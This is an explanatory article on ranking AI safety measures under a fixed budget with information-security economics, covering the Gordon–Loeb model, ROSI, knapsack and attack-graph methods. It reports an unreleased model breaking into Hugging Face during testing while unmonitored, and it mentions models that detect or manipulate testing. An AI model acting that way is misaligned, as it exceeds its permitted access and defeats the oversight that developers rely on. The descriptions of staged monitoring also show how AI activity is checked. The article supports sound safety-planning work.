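# Ranking AI Safety Measures Under a Limited Budget with the Economics of Security Investment

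## What does it mean to rank AI safety measures under a fixed budget?

Firms that build or run AI systems try to keep them from doing harm by testing models before release, screening user requests, monitoring the systems' behavior, and paying people to check the results. No firm can pay for every available measure, so each has to decide what to buy first and what to go without. Security departments have faced a similar choice for decades, and since about 2000 economists and computer scientists have built formal models that compare the cost of a protective measure with the losses it prevents. This field is called the economics of information security.

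In security, a control is any measure meant to reduce the chance or size of a loss. An AI safety measure is a control applied to an AI system. Ranking such measures under a budget means ordering them by how much loss each one prevents for its cost, given the money available. The order also depends heavily on which measures are already in place.

### Three measures and what they cost

A hypothetical firm lets an AI agent (a model that acts through software instead of only answering questions) work on its customers' accounts. The firm has $600,000 a year for safety and three proposals to choose from.

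One measure is an evaluation before release, a test of what the agent can do or tends to do that informs a decision about it. Staff give the agent tasks in a copy of the real system, leave it access it should not use, and record how often it goes wrong. This takes staff time and computing power and delays the release, but rushing can make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says on its policy page that in 2024 it lengthened the interval between rounds of evaluation from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. An evaluation reduces losses only if the firm acts on the result by fixing the agent, restricting it or withholding it.

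Another proposal is monitoring, the automated checking of a system's inputs, outputs or actions while it is in use. Checking everything thoroughly would be very expensive, so developers monitor in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment). They pass suspicious cases to costlier automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If a serious security breach looks likely, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

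OpenAI puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run models rather than train them), and says the figure varies widely between workloads. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a fifth of the machine, which is too broad because the percentage applies only to the monitored work, not to all of the company's computing. Monitoring that blocks requests also stops some legitimate ones, which is presumably why Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for trusted users to be exempt from its classifier guards, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content.

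The remaining proposal is human review, where a person checks the agent's output or action before or after it takes effect. A reviewer who checks beforehand can stop a wrong deletion, but every action has to wait for a person. Checking afterwards avoids the delay, but the reviewer can then only limit the damage. Most of the cost is wages, and it grows with the number of actions, whereas an evaluation costs about the same whether the agent goes on to handle a thousand accounts or a million. Developers therefore try to send only a small part of the traffic to reviewers. In a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024, a cheap model could scan content first, a stronger model would analyze whatever looked suspicious, and human reviewers would handle edge cases.

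### Expected loss, residual loss and marginal benefit

Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose that without any of the three measures there is a 50% chance each year that the agent destroys customer data, which costs $1 million to put right, and a 5% chance that it leaks data on a large scale, which costs $30 million. Expected loss is the probability of each loss times its size, added up over a stated period:

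0.50 × $1 million + 0.05 × $30 million = $2 million a year

In nineteen years out of twenty the firm loses $1 million or nothing, and in the other it loses at least $30 million, so no actual year matches the average. The average is still the natural starting point for a budget because it lets the firm compare frequent small losses with rare large ones.

Residual loss is the expected loss that remains once a control is in place. Suppose each of the three measures, used alone, performs as follows.

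| Measure | Cost per year | Share of expected loss prevented | Residual loss | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | $200,000 | 30% | $1.4 million | $3.00 |
| Monitoring | $300,000 | 50% | $1.0 million | $3.33 |
| Human review | $400,000 | 60% | $0.8 million | $3.00 |

Monitoring has the best return per dollar. A firm that buys it first has $300,000 left, enough for the evaluation but not for human review. If each measure prevents a fixed share of whatever loss the others leave, monitoring and evaluation together reduce the loss to $2 million × 0.5 × 0.7, or $700,000. Evaluation and human review together use the whole budget and reduce the loss to $2 million × 0.7 × 0.4, or $560,000. The second pair costs $100,000 more but prevents $140,000 more in losses, so the best pair the firm can afford does not include monitoring.

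The reason is that a measure's marginal benefit, the further reduction in expected loss from adding it, depends on the measures already in place. Monitoring on its own is worth $1 million a year. Added to evaluation and human review, it lowers the residual loss by $280,000, from $560,000 to $280,000, but costs $300,000. A firm that cared only about expected loss would then turn it down, even with a larger budget.

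This calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the measures are independent, so their effects can be multiplied. If the monitor and the reviewers both rely on the agent's own account of what it did, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the second one bought will add less than calculated. The second assumption is that each measure cuts both kinds of loss by the same share. This matters because three quarters of the expected loss comes from the leak. A monitor that stopped half of the deletions and none of the leaks would have a catch rate (the share of harmful events that it detects or stops) of 45%, but it would prevent only $250,000 of the $2 million expected loss, which is less than the monitor costs.

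A real firm has many more than three measures to choose from. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 published frameworks and sorts nearly all of them into 23 subcategories under four headings: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. It does not evaluate the measures' effectiveness, cost or interaction effects, which are the inputs that had to be invented for the worked example.

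### Why the methods come from cybersecurity

Serious breaches are rare for any one firm, so a security department learns little from its own history about whether its spending worked. When a firm strengthens one point of entry, attackers try another, so a control's record from last year may be a poor guide to this year. A year without breaches could be the result of good controls or luck. Security economists developed models to deal with these difficulties, including the Gordon–Loeb model of 2002, which computes how much to spend on protecting a given set of information.

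All of these difficulties recur with AI: serious incidents are uncommon, people work hard to get models to ignore their restrictions, and nobody can point to the disaster that a monitor averted. Developers do look to aviation and nuclear power, which have more rigorous traditions of safety analysis. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in these industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that matching the industries' rigor is hard when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

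The fit with cybersecurity is also far from perfect. The record of losses is much thinner for AI, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI risk. AI systems also change quickly, so a firm may measure a monitor's catch rate on one model and replace that model a few months later. The rules change nearly as fast. Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into effect between February and July 2026. An AI system may also recognize that it is being tested, a problem with no close parallel in ordinary software. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend), partly because AI may become better able to detect and manipulate testing.

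In the worked example, the firm bore all the losses, but an AI system can also injure people who have no dealings with the firm. Economists call such a loss an externality. The effect of one firm's spending also depends partly on its rivals. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that some measures protect society effectively only if all the relevant organizations provide similar protection.

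The last difference is the possible size of the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Anthropic's policy extends to weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. There is no loss record from which to estimate the probability of such events. Yet if a firm adds even one of them to the sum above, that event may outweigh all the other entries at almost any probability the firm guesses.

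### How frontier developers choose now

Frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly do not publish rankings of their safety measures. They use capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model pose a severe risk without extra protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found such thresholds in most of the policies it covered.

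In Google's version, the company analyzes the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. It runs "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to that level, with alert thresholds designed to trip before the model reaches it. An alert leads to a response plan, which usually combines security measures that protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft with deployment measures such as safety training and monitoring. Google then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether it is acceptable.

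OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows the same logic. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and at the "Critical" threshold the requirement also covers development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical, which qualified because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. *Path to Astra* also reported a need for stronger safeguards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a combination of alignment work (getting models to behave as intended), isolated test environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring.

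In economic terms, "sufficiently minimized" is a risk limit (the largest expected loss or probability of a stated harm that a firm will accept) without a number. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, make this their central criticism of what they call "if-then" practice. Because developers do not measure the risk itself, they cannot know how much the triggered measures reduce it or show that the measures are enough. Touzet and colleagues add that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, which also depends on who would misuse the model, against which targets, and by what route. In the worked example, the developer has established that the agent can leak data and has bought several measures in response, but the columns for loss prevented and residual loss remain empty.

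Both papers date from December 2025, and the frameworks have since changed somewhat. According to its governance framework, OpenAI now estimates the severity and probability of harm for three groups of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But its published tiers still describe capabilities, and it relies on a "holistic judgment" to determine that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its policy requires them to discuss how effective the measures are and to analyze the remaining risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, welcomed the reports as more transparent but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Google says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

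Developers do now address residual risk, so the original diagnosis needs softening. But the information they have committed to publish would still not be enough to rank safety measures. A firm choosing between more reviewers and a better monitor needs to know how much each would reduce risk, and even an accurate estimate of the total risk left by all its measures together does not include that.

A developer can set a threshold before anybody knows the probability of a disaster, and a rule fixed in advance is harder to bargain away when a release date is near. But a threshold only determines when a firm must act. The firm still has to decide how much of each measure to buy and where to apply it, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how that decision can go wrong. The company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs,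 which it considered the riskiest workloads, and had not covered every run that used tools. One of its unreleased models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol, which adds overhead to all of that work.

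## How do security investment models decide how much to spend?

Most protection has diminishing returns. Early spending closes the obvious gaps, later spending goes on rarer ones, and eventually another dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss. A firm that cares only about expected loss should stop there. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) turned this rule into a model. Later researchers have extended and criticized the model, and in 2026 it was applied to AI.

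### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model covers one firm, one period and one "information set", such as a customer list or a website. It has four ingredients:

- The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on protection.
- The loss, L, is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. A 50% chance of an attack that would cost $20 million gives L = $10 million.
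- The spending, z, is new money, on top of the protection the firm already has.
- The breach function, S(z, v), gives the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z.

Without new spending the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers it to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is

vL − S(z, v)L − z

The firm picks the z that makes this as large as possible. At that point the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

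Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. With enough spending, the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes, but never to zero. Spending affects only whether attacks succeed, not how many occur or how much damage they do. They also assume the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it is indifferent between losing $50,000 for certain and a 5% chance of losing $1 million. Few people would be risk-neutral about a catastrophe, so the model excludes catastrophic losses.

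Two families of breach function meet these conditions. In the inverse-power family, S = v/(az + 1)^b, and in the exponential family, S = v^(az + 1). The constants a and b describe how productive the spending is.

For example, in the inverse-power family with b = 1, v = 0.5, L = $10 million and a = 2 per $1 million spent, the expected loss before any spending is $5 million. The firm wants to minimize the residual loss plus the spending, which is 5/(2z + 1) + z with z in millions of dollars. The slope is zero when (2z + 1)² = 10, so the best amount to spend is about $1.08 million, or 22% of the expected loss.

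| New spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Residual loss | Residual loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| $0.50 million | 25% | $2.50 million | $3.00 million |
| $1.08 million | 16% | $1.58 million | $2.66 million |
| $2.00 million | 10% | $1.00 million | $3.00 million |
| $3.00 million | 7% | $0.71 million | $3.71 million |

The first dollar prevents about $10 of expected loss. A firm that raises its spending from $1.08 million to $3 million suffers fewer breaches, but it pays $1.92 million to prevent $0.87 million of loss.

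The total stays within $90,000 of its minimum for any spending between $0.75 million and $1.5 million, so a rough answer is good enough if the breach function is right. A mistake about the value of a can matter more. With a = 0.8 the best spending is $1.25 million, but with a = 8 it is $0.67 million, because a small amount then removes most of the risk. When a is 0.2 or below, the best spending is zero. A small budget can therefore be justified when controls are either very good or very bad.

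### Where the 37% ceiling comes from

The best-known result in the paper is that, for both families, optimal spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37% (e is the constant 2.718…). The exponential family gives the shortest derivation. For a fixed v, its formula is the same as S = v·exp(−kz), with k = a·ln(1/v). Each extra dollar then removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. The firm minimizes vL·exp(−kz) + z, and setting the slope to zero gives

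kvL·exp(−kz) = 1, so z = ln(kvL)/k

Writing x for kvL and dividing by the expected loss gives

optimal spending ÷ expected loss = ln(x)/x

Here x is the amount of loss that the first dollar prevents. If x is below 1, the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss and later dollars prevent even less, so the firm should spend nothing. Above 1, the ratio rises until its slope, (1 − ln x)/x², reaches zero at x = e, where the ratio is 1/e, or about 37%. It then falls to 23% at x = 10 and under 5% at x = 100.

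The highest possible ratio in the inverse-power family is (b/(b + 1))^(b + 1). This is 25% when b = 1 and 30% when b = 2, and it approaches 37% as b grows.

The ceiling is a percentage of the expected loss, not of the asset's value, and it is a maximum rather than a target. In the worked case the ceiling is $1.84 million, and a firm that spent that much would be about $250,000 worse off than if it spent the optimal amount. The ceiling applies only to new spending, z, not to the firm's whole security budget.

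Gordon and Loeb also concluded that the most vulnerable information set is not always the best one to protect. In the exponential family, k shrinks toward zero as v approaches 1, so spending on a nearly defenseless system achieves very little. In their example, with L = $400,000, the firm should spend nothing when v is below roughly 0.1 or above roughly 0.7. In the inverse-power family, however, the optimal spending keeps rising with vulnerability once any spending is worthwhile, so a firm that has not measured its breach function cannot tell which advice applies.

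### When the ceiling fails

Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that the ceiling does not hold for every breach function that meets the 2002 paper's assumptions, a question that paper had left open. The counterexample starts from S = v(1 − z/B)^m, where B is the sum that would buy complete security. As m falls toward 2, optimal spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. Because the original assumptions rule out complete security, Willemson adjusts the far end of the curve to keep the breach probability just above zero, without moving the optimum. Dropping the condition that the curvature changes without jumps lets m approach 1, and optimal spending can then approach the entire expected loss.

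In the limiting case, every dollar of security spending prevents the same amount of loss. If $4.5 million would eliminate an expected loss of $5 million, each dollar would prevent about $1.11 of loss, so the firm should spend the full $4.5 million, which is 90% of the expected loss.

Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, also in 2006. They depart further from the original model, for instance by using an S-shaped curve, where early spending achieves little and returns rise before they fall. Large set-up costs have a similar effect. If the firm in the worked case had to pay $1 million for a system before any other spending had an effect, it would still gain by going ahead, and would spend $2.08 million in total, or 42% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their ceiling depends on there being no such fixed costs.

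The ceiling does hold whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with proving this independently in 2012. The exponential family only just qualifies, because each dollar removes the same share. Willemson's function does not meet the condition because its last dollars remove nearly all of the remaining risk.

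The 37% rule therefore requires a specific form of diminishing returns, stronger than the original assumptions do. Whether real controls behave this way is an empirical question, and Willemson saw no reason to assume that any real vulnerability follows either of the original families.

### Attackers who respond and attacks that cluster

The original model also holds the probability of an attack fixed, whereas real attackers look at the defenses before deciding how hard to try. In Ebel and Mitra's version, the defender spends first, and the attacker then chooses how many attempts to make by weighing the cost of each one against the possible gain. If each attempt is unlikely enough to succeed, a rational attacker makes none. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching that point the price of deterrence.

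In one example, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. By the model's formula, deterring the attacker requires cutting the success rate of an attempt to about 9.5%. This costs about $24,000 for a system with an initial vulnerability of v = 0.5. The cost rises steeply with vulnerability. Just below v = 0.8, the defender should spend about $94,000, almost the whole loss, but above that level it should spend nothing.

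The best policy can jump like this because spending too little to deter the attacker may backfire. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first tries harder to compensate, and gives up only once spending is high enough. Depending on the starting vulnerability, the defender's best choice is to spend enough for full deterrence, a moderate amount, or nothing.

For AI, this approach fits deliberate misuse much better than accidents. Someone trying to extract dangerous instructions from a model may move on if the attempts become too expensive. Expense does not deter an agent that deletes the wrong records by mistake, so the smoother Gordon–Loeb calculation suits accidents better.

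Attacks also come in bursts, for example after someone publishes a vulnerability. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) represents this with a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. In the paper's example, each attack triggers 0.6 further attacks on average, which makes the long-run attack rate two and a half times the baseline.

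In Callegaro and colleagues' model, a firm adjusts its rate of spending as attacks arrive, while the protection it has already bought loses value over time. They report that this policy significantly outperforms both a fixed budget and a policy that ignores the clustering of attacks. They assume that the size of each loss does not depend on how many attacks are under way, which they say may be unrealistic.

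Both additions seem relevant to AI. A method of getting around a model's restrictions can spread quickly among users, and a monitor tuned to one model may lose value when the firm replaces that model. A firm facing these problems probably needs a reserve and a rule for spending it, as well as an annual budget.

### Two applications to AI

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the ceiling to AI agents in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They add up the cost of human review capacity, circuit breakers (automatic stops) and records of what the agents did, and compare the total with the expected harm from the agents' actions. They conclude that the budget should not exceed a third of that harm, and that a firm that spends more is "over-insuring".

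Comparing the two figures is sensible, but the limit does not follow, and a formula in the same book contradicts it. The formula balances the cost of reviewing an agent's actions against the harm from unreviewed ones, which grows as errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Suppose each review costs $1. In the book's medium-stakes example, an unreviewed action then causes 80 cents of expected harm if nearly all other actions are reviewed, and $2 if none are. Under the formula, the best review rate is about 92%, which costs 92 cents per action, or 46% of the $2 of harm expected without any review.

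Like Willemson's function, the formula exceeds the ceiling because it lets a finite sum buy complete safety, with the last reviews removing all the remaining risk. This result depends on the assumption that review catches everything, and imperfect reviewers would change the numbers. Darapaneni and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has estimated the formula's parameters, so the 46% is no better a guide to real budgets than the one-third figure.

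Firms often buy review and monitoring by paying to check some share of an agent's actions. If all actions were equally risky, checking twice as many would prevent twice as much harm, and returns would not diminish. Returns diminish only if the firm checks the riskiest actions first, which requires knowing which ones those are. A firm can misjudge this, as OpenAI did when it failed to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face.

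Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, uses the theory differently, to ask how the need for defense changes as AI improves. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend defending it. The probability of a breach is deployment ÷ (deployment + defense), and the damage from a breach is λ × deployment × θ. Here θ is the AI's capability, and λ reflects how badly the firm's systems contain a breach. For any level of deployment, the best defense per unit deployed is

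√(λθ) − 1

or zero when λθ is 1 or less. More capable AI therefore needs more defense per unit. The table applies Choi's formulas with λ = 4 and the firm's organizational readiness, which raises the productivity of deployment, also set at 4. The units are arbitrary.

| Capability (θ) | Best defense per unit deployed | Best deployment | Total defense | Defense as a share of the undefended loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
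| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 19% |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 14% |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm halves its deployment, because the extra security burden outweighs the extra productivity. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It occurs only when λ is above 1, and in this example it reverses once capability passes 4.

The last column follows from the older model. For a given deployment, Choi's breach probability belongs to the inverse-power family with b = 1, so optimal defense spending never exceeds 25% of the undefended loss. As capability grows, this spending rises per unit but becomes a smaller share of the amount at stake.

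All of this assumes that firms give more capable systems more access and authority. Choi presents this as a condition for the result, not as a general fact about AI. A 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in the paper found that 74% of organizations give AI agents more privileges than they need. That suggests carelessness about access, but, as Choi acknowledges, it does not show that access grows with capability. If a firm upgrades a model without expanding the model's permissions, the extra damage disappears, and so does the need for more defense per unit.

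In this model, greater capability increases only the damage done after someone has compromised the system. In the Hugging Face case, the AI system itself carried out the break-in, and greater capability presumably made that more likely. Choi's formula could therefore understate how much defense a highly capable agent needs, even if its permissions stay narrow.

Some of the original assumptions fit AI reasonably well. A firm can often add reviewers or monitoring in small steps, and risk neutrality is a fair approximation for routine errors with bounded losses. The bigger problem is estimating the inputs. Gordon and Loeb said in 2002 that there was no simple way to determine the probabilities of attack and breach, and the thinner loss record for AI makes this harder still. If losses are so heavy-tailed that their average is infinite, 37% of the expected loss is not a usable number. The original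 model also leaves out losses borne by others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which has a result similar to Gordon and Loeb's, adds the effects of market conditions on how much firms invest.

### A total, but no ranking

Even with perfect inputs, a firm could use the model only to decide how much to spend, because it has one spending variable, z, and one curve for what that spending achieves. Gordon and Loeb note that it does not show how to divide a joint security budget between information and other assets. It also does not show how to divide the money between a monitor and a team of reviewers. Choi's model has the same gap. It treats λ as the result of past decisions, so a firm cannot use it to compare a dollar spent on monitoring with a dollar spent on narrowing an agent's access.

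Later work divides the money mostly among the things to protect. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) sets out a four-step method in which a firm values each information set, estimates its vulnerability, calculates the expected losses, and adds money to each set as long as the next $1 million prevents at least $1 million of loss. In its example, a $100 million set with a 60% chance of a breach receives $4 million, while an equally valuable set with an 80% chance receives only $3 million, because the example assumes different breach functions for the two sets. Managers decide what to buy with each set's money, and the method assumes they will choose the most productive options first.

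*SECAdvisor* (Franco, Omlin and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning tool that separates how much to spend from what to buy. The tool uses the Gordon–Loeb model to calculate a budget for each part of a company's data. A recommendation engine then suggests products, and the tool compares them by return on security investment (ROSI), which is the loss a product avoids minus its cost, divided by its cost.

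The hypothetical firm with three safety measures and an expected loss of $2 million shows why the second decision cannot simply follow the first. With the same figures as before but no $600,000 cap, these are its best purchases at each level of spending:

| Spending | Best purchase | Residual loss | Residual loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Evaluation | $1,400,000 | $1,600,000 |
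| $300,000 | Monitoring | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| $400,000 | Human review | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $500,000 | Evaluation and monitoring | $700,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $600,000 | Evaluation and human review | $560,000 | $1,160,000 |
| $700,000 | Monitoring and human review | $400,000 | $1,100,000 |
| $900,000 | All three | $280,000 | $1,180,000 |

The spending and residual-loss figures serve as this firm's breach function, and they are enough to identify $700,000 as the best total. But to draw up the table, the firm first had to find the best purchase at every budget. That purchase includes monitoring at $300,000, $500,000 and $700,000, but not at $400,000 or $600,000. A Gordon–Loeb calculation starts from the finished breach function, so the firm must solve the ranking problem before it can use the model.

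## How do the models choose among controls, and how good is the evidence behind the choice?

The simplest way to choose controls is to score each one separately and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. A common score is return on security investment (ROSI), which is the loss a control avoids minus its cost, divided by its cost.

A control that costs $100,000 and avoids $250,000 of expected loss has a ROSI of 1.5, so each dollar comes back with another $1.50. Ranking by ROSI is quick, but it can pick the wrong controls. Suppose a firm has $300,000 to spend and three controls to choose from:

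| Control | Cost | Loss avoided | ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $250,000 | 1.5 |
| B | $200,000 | $440,000 | 1.2 |
| C | $150,000 | $345,000 | 1.3 |

If the firm buys controls in order of ROSI, it buys A and then C. They cost $250,000 and avoid $595,000 in losses, and the remaining $50,000 is too little for B. If the firm bought A and B instead, it would spend the full $300,000 and avoid $690,000. The extra $50,000 would prevent another $95,000 in losses.

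The ROSI ranking fails here because the firm can't buy part of a control. If it could spend its last $50,000 on a quarter of B, following the ROSI order would be optimal and would avoid $705,000 in losses. This kind of mistake never costs more than the loss that one control would have avoided, so it matters much less to a firm buying fifty small controls than to one choosing among a few large ones.

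The $690,000 also assumes that A and B prevent different losses. If they overlap, so that B would also prevent half of the loss that A prevents, the two together avoid only $565,000. A and C are then the better pair again, provided that those two do not overlap. This change in ranking happens once B duplicates 38% of what A prevents, or 18% if the firm can keep the money it does not spend. The firm therefore only needs to know whether the overlap is above or below the relevant threshold. It cannot work this out from ROSI figures, because each one describes a control on its own.

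### Choosing sets of controls

Integer optimization deals with both problems by comparing whole sets. Let a, b and c equal 1 if the firm buys the control and 0 if it does not. With the overlap included, and amounts in thousands of dollars, the firm has to maximize

250a + 440b + 345c − 125ab

subject to 100a + 200b + 150c ≤ 300

The term −125ab corrects the double counting when the firm buys both A and B. Computer scientists call choosing the best set of items within a budget a knapsack problem. Three controls allow only eight sets, so a person can check them all. Each additional control doubles the number, and 110 controls allow about 10³³ sets, so a solver has to rule out large groups of sets without checking each one.

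Estimating every overlap separately would also take a lot of work. Léveillé and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, avoid this by assuming independence, as in the example with three safety measures. Two controls with effectiveness p and q then have a combined effectiveness of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), so controls rated 0.5 and 0.8 have a combined effectiveness of 0.9.

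Léveillé and Jaskolka's tool also handles dependencies, where one control is useless without another. In one of their examples, a control costs only 2 units but requires two others, so a firm that wants it must spend 8 units in total. They object that most optimization methods need probabilities that practitioners are unlikely to know. Their tool instead uses an analyst's ratings of each control and a guess about what the attacker will target, so it still depends on judgment.

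The combination formula treats controls as layers that every attack has to pass through, but attackers can often go around them. An attack graph represents the different routes an attacker can take. Each point is a level of access, and each line is a step that gives the attacker more access. Each step has a probability of success, and a control lowers that probability for certain steps.

*Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022) gives a small example in which the defender can afford two of four controls. One pair cuts the success rates of the steps it covers to 10% and 20%, but it leaves one route to the target open, so the attacker still succeeds every time. Another pair, with the same two success rates, covers every route and cuts the attacker's best chance to 20%. No control lowers that chance on its own, because each leaves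 some route open. Scored separately, all four would have a return on security investment (ROSI) of −1, and a firm that ranked by ROSI would buy none.

The optimization therefore has two levels. For each set of controls within the budget, the software finds the attacker's most promising route, then selects the set that makes this route least promising. Buczkowski and colleagues applied the method to the control system of a medium-sized utility company. Costs are in the model's own units, and indirect cost is mostly inconvenience to staff.

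| Set of controls | Direct cost | Indirect cost | Chance that the likeliest attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| Low-cost | 269 | 898 | 5% |
| Medium-cost | 1,124 | 1,230 | 2.5% |
| High-cost | 1,505 | 1,868 | 1% |
| Everything | 2,042 | 2,028 | 0.5% |

The low-cost set achieves most of the reduction for 13% of the full price, partly because employees bear much of the burden. They lose most remote access to the plant, need a physical key to log in, and can no longer use their own USB drives.

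The percentages are less precise than they look. To estimate how likely each attack step was to succeed, the researchers counted documented cases of hackers using it and divided by ten. They graded each control as low, medium, high or very high, and converted the grades into multipliers from 0.7 down to 0.1. They acknowledge that these grades are analysts' opinions and that the results still need validation.

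### Attackers who move to the weakest point

Game-theoretic models treat the attacker as a second player who looks for the least protected target. Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, tested three ways of spending a budget against such an attacker. They used twelve common software weaknesses and seven controls from a well-known list by the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Each control had several levels of strictness, and stricter levels had worse side effects, such as slower systems and lower morale.

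The full game evaluates every affordable package of controls against every target at once. The knapsack method picks one level for each control, within the budget, to protect the weakest target as well as possible. The hybrid method first solves a small game for each control to find the best way to deploy it, then combines the results with a knapsack calculation.

None of the three methods was best in every case. On small budgets, the full game generally protected the weakest target better than the other two did. On larger budgets, the hybrid did better, and only the hybrid ever covered that target fully. Its advantage grew as indirect costs rose. When Fielder and colleagues set these costs to zero, the hybrid and the knapsack gave identical answers, and the full game did at least as well.

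The methods also recommended different purchases from the same data. With a budget of 18 units (buying everything would cost 82), the hybrid recommended mainly strict malware defenses, plus basic versions of three other controls. The knapsack recommended weaker malware defenses, stricter system configuration and some protection for application software. The full game recommended a mixture of four packages in set proportions, which Fielder and colleagues interpret as the share of devices that should receive each control. They worry that staff would misapply such complicated advice and end up with a weaker defense than a simpler plan would provide.

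This comparison shows which method finds the best answer within the model, but not which one leads to fewer breaches, because the researchers derived the controls' effectiveness from published scores for software weaknesses rather than from the experience of real firms.

Fielder and colleagues also assume that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) gives the attacker separate goals, which the defender can only guess. For each possible set of controls, the defender simulates many versions of the attacker, with different preferences and beliefs, and works out which attack each version would choose. The defender then uses the share of versions that choose an attack as the probability of that attack.

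The example is a document-management company with 60 employees and a competitor that might try to knock its service offline. The probability of an attack depends on what the company buys, so a control's estimated benefit includes the attacks it discourages as well as those it blocks. A fixed ROSI figure leaves out this deterrent effect. Including it requires more guesses, about what the attacker wants and how much the attacker fears detection.

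### Fifty precautions out of 110

Many firms have neither the data nor the staff for such models. Barnir, Gandal and colleagues (2025), in *A cost-benefit approach to optimizing security precaution adoption*, applied a much simpler method to the 110 precautions in a standard called NIST SP 800-171. The US Department of Defense requires contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to adopt all 110, and the deadline was January 1, 2018. The paper cites a 2022 industry survey in which only about half of contractors had reported a compliance score, and those contractors had implemented 30% of the precautions on average.

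The researchers asked six experts in the standard to rate each precaution from 1 to 5 for both benefit (how much it reduces risk) and cost (expense and difficulty). This took each expert about four hours. The researchers defined value as benefit minus cost, discarded the highest and lowest of the six values for each precaution, and averaged the other four. They then compared several shorter lists.

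| Precautions included | Number | Total benefit | Total cost | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 110 | 351 | 265 | 86 |
| Only those with positive value | 87 | 291 | 197 | 93 |
| Positive value and benefit of at least 2.5 | 76 | 268 | 181 | 85 |
| The 50 with the highest value | 50 | 178 | 106 | 72 |
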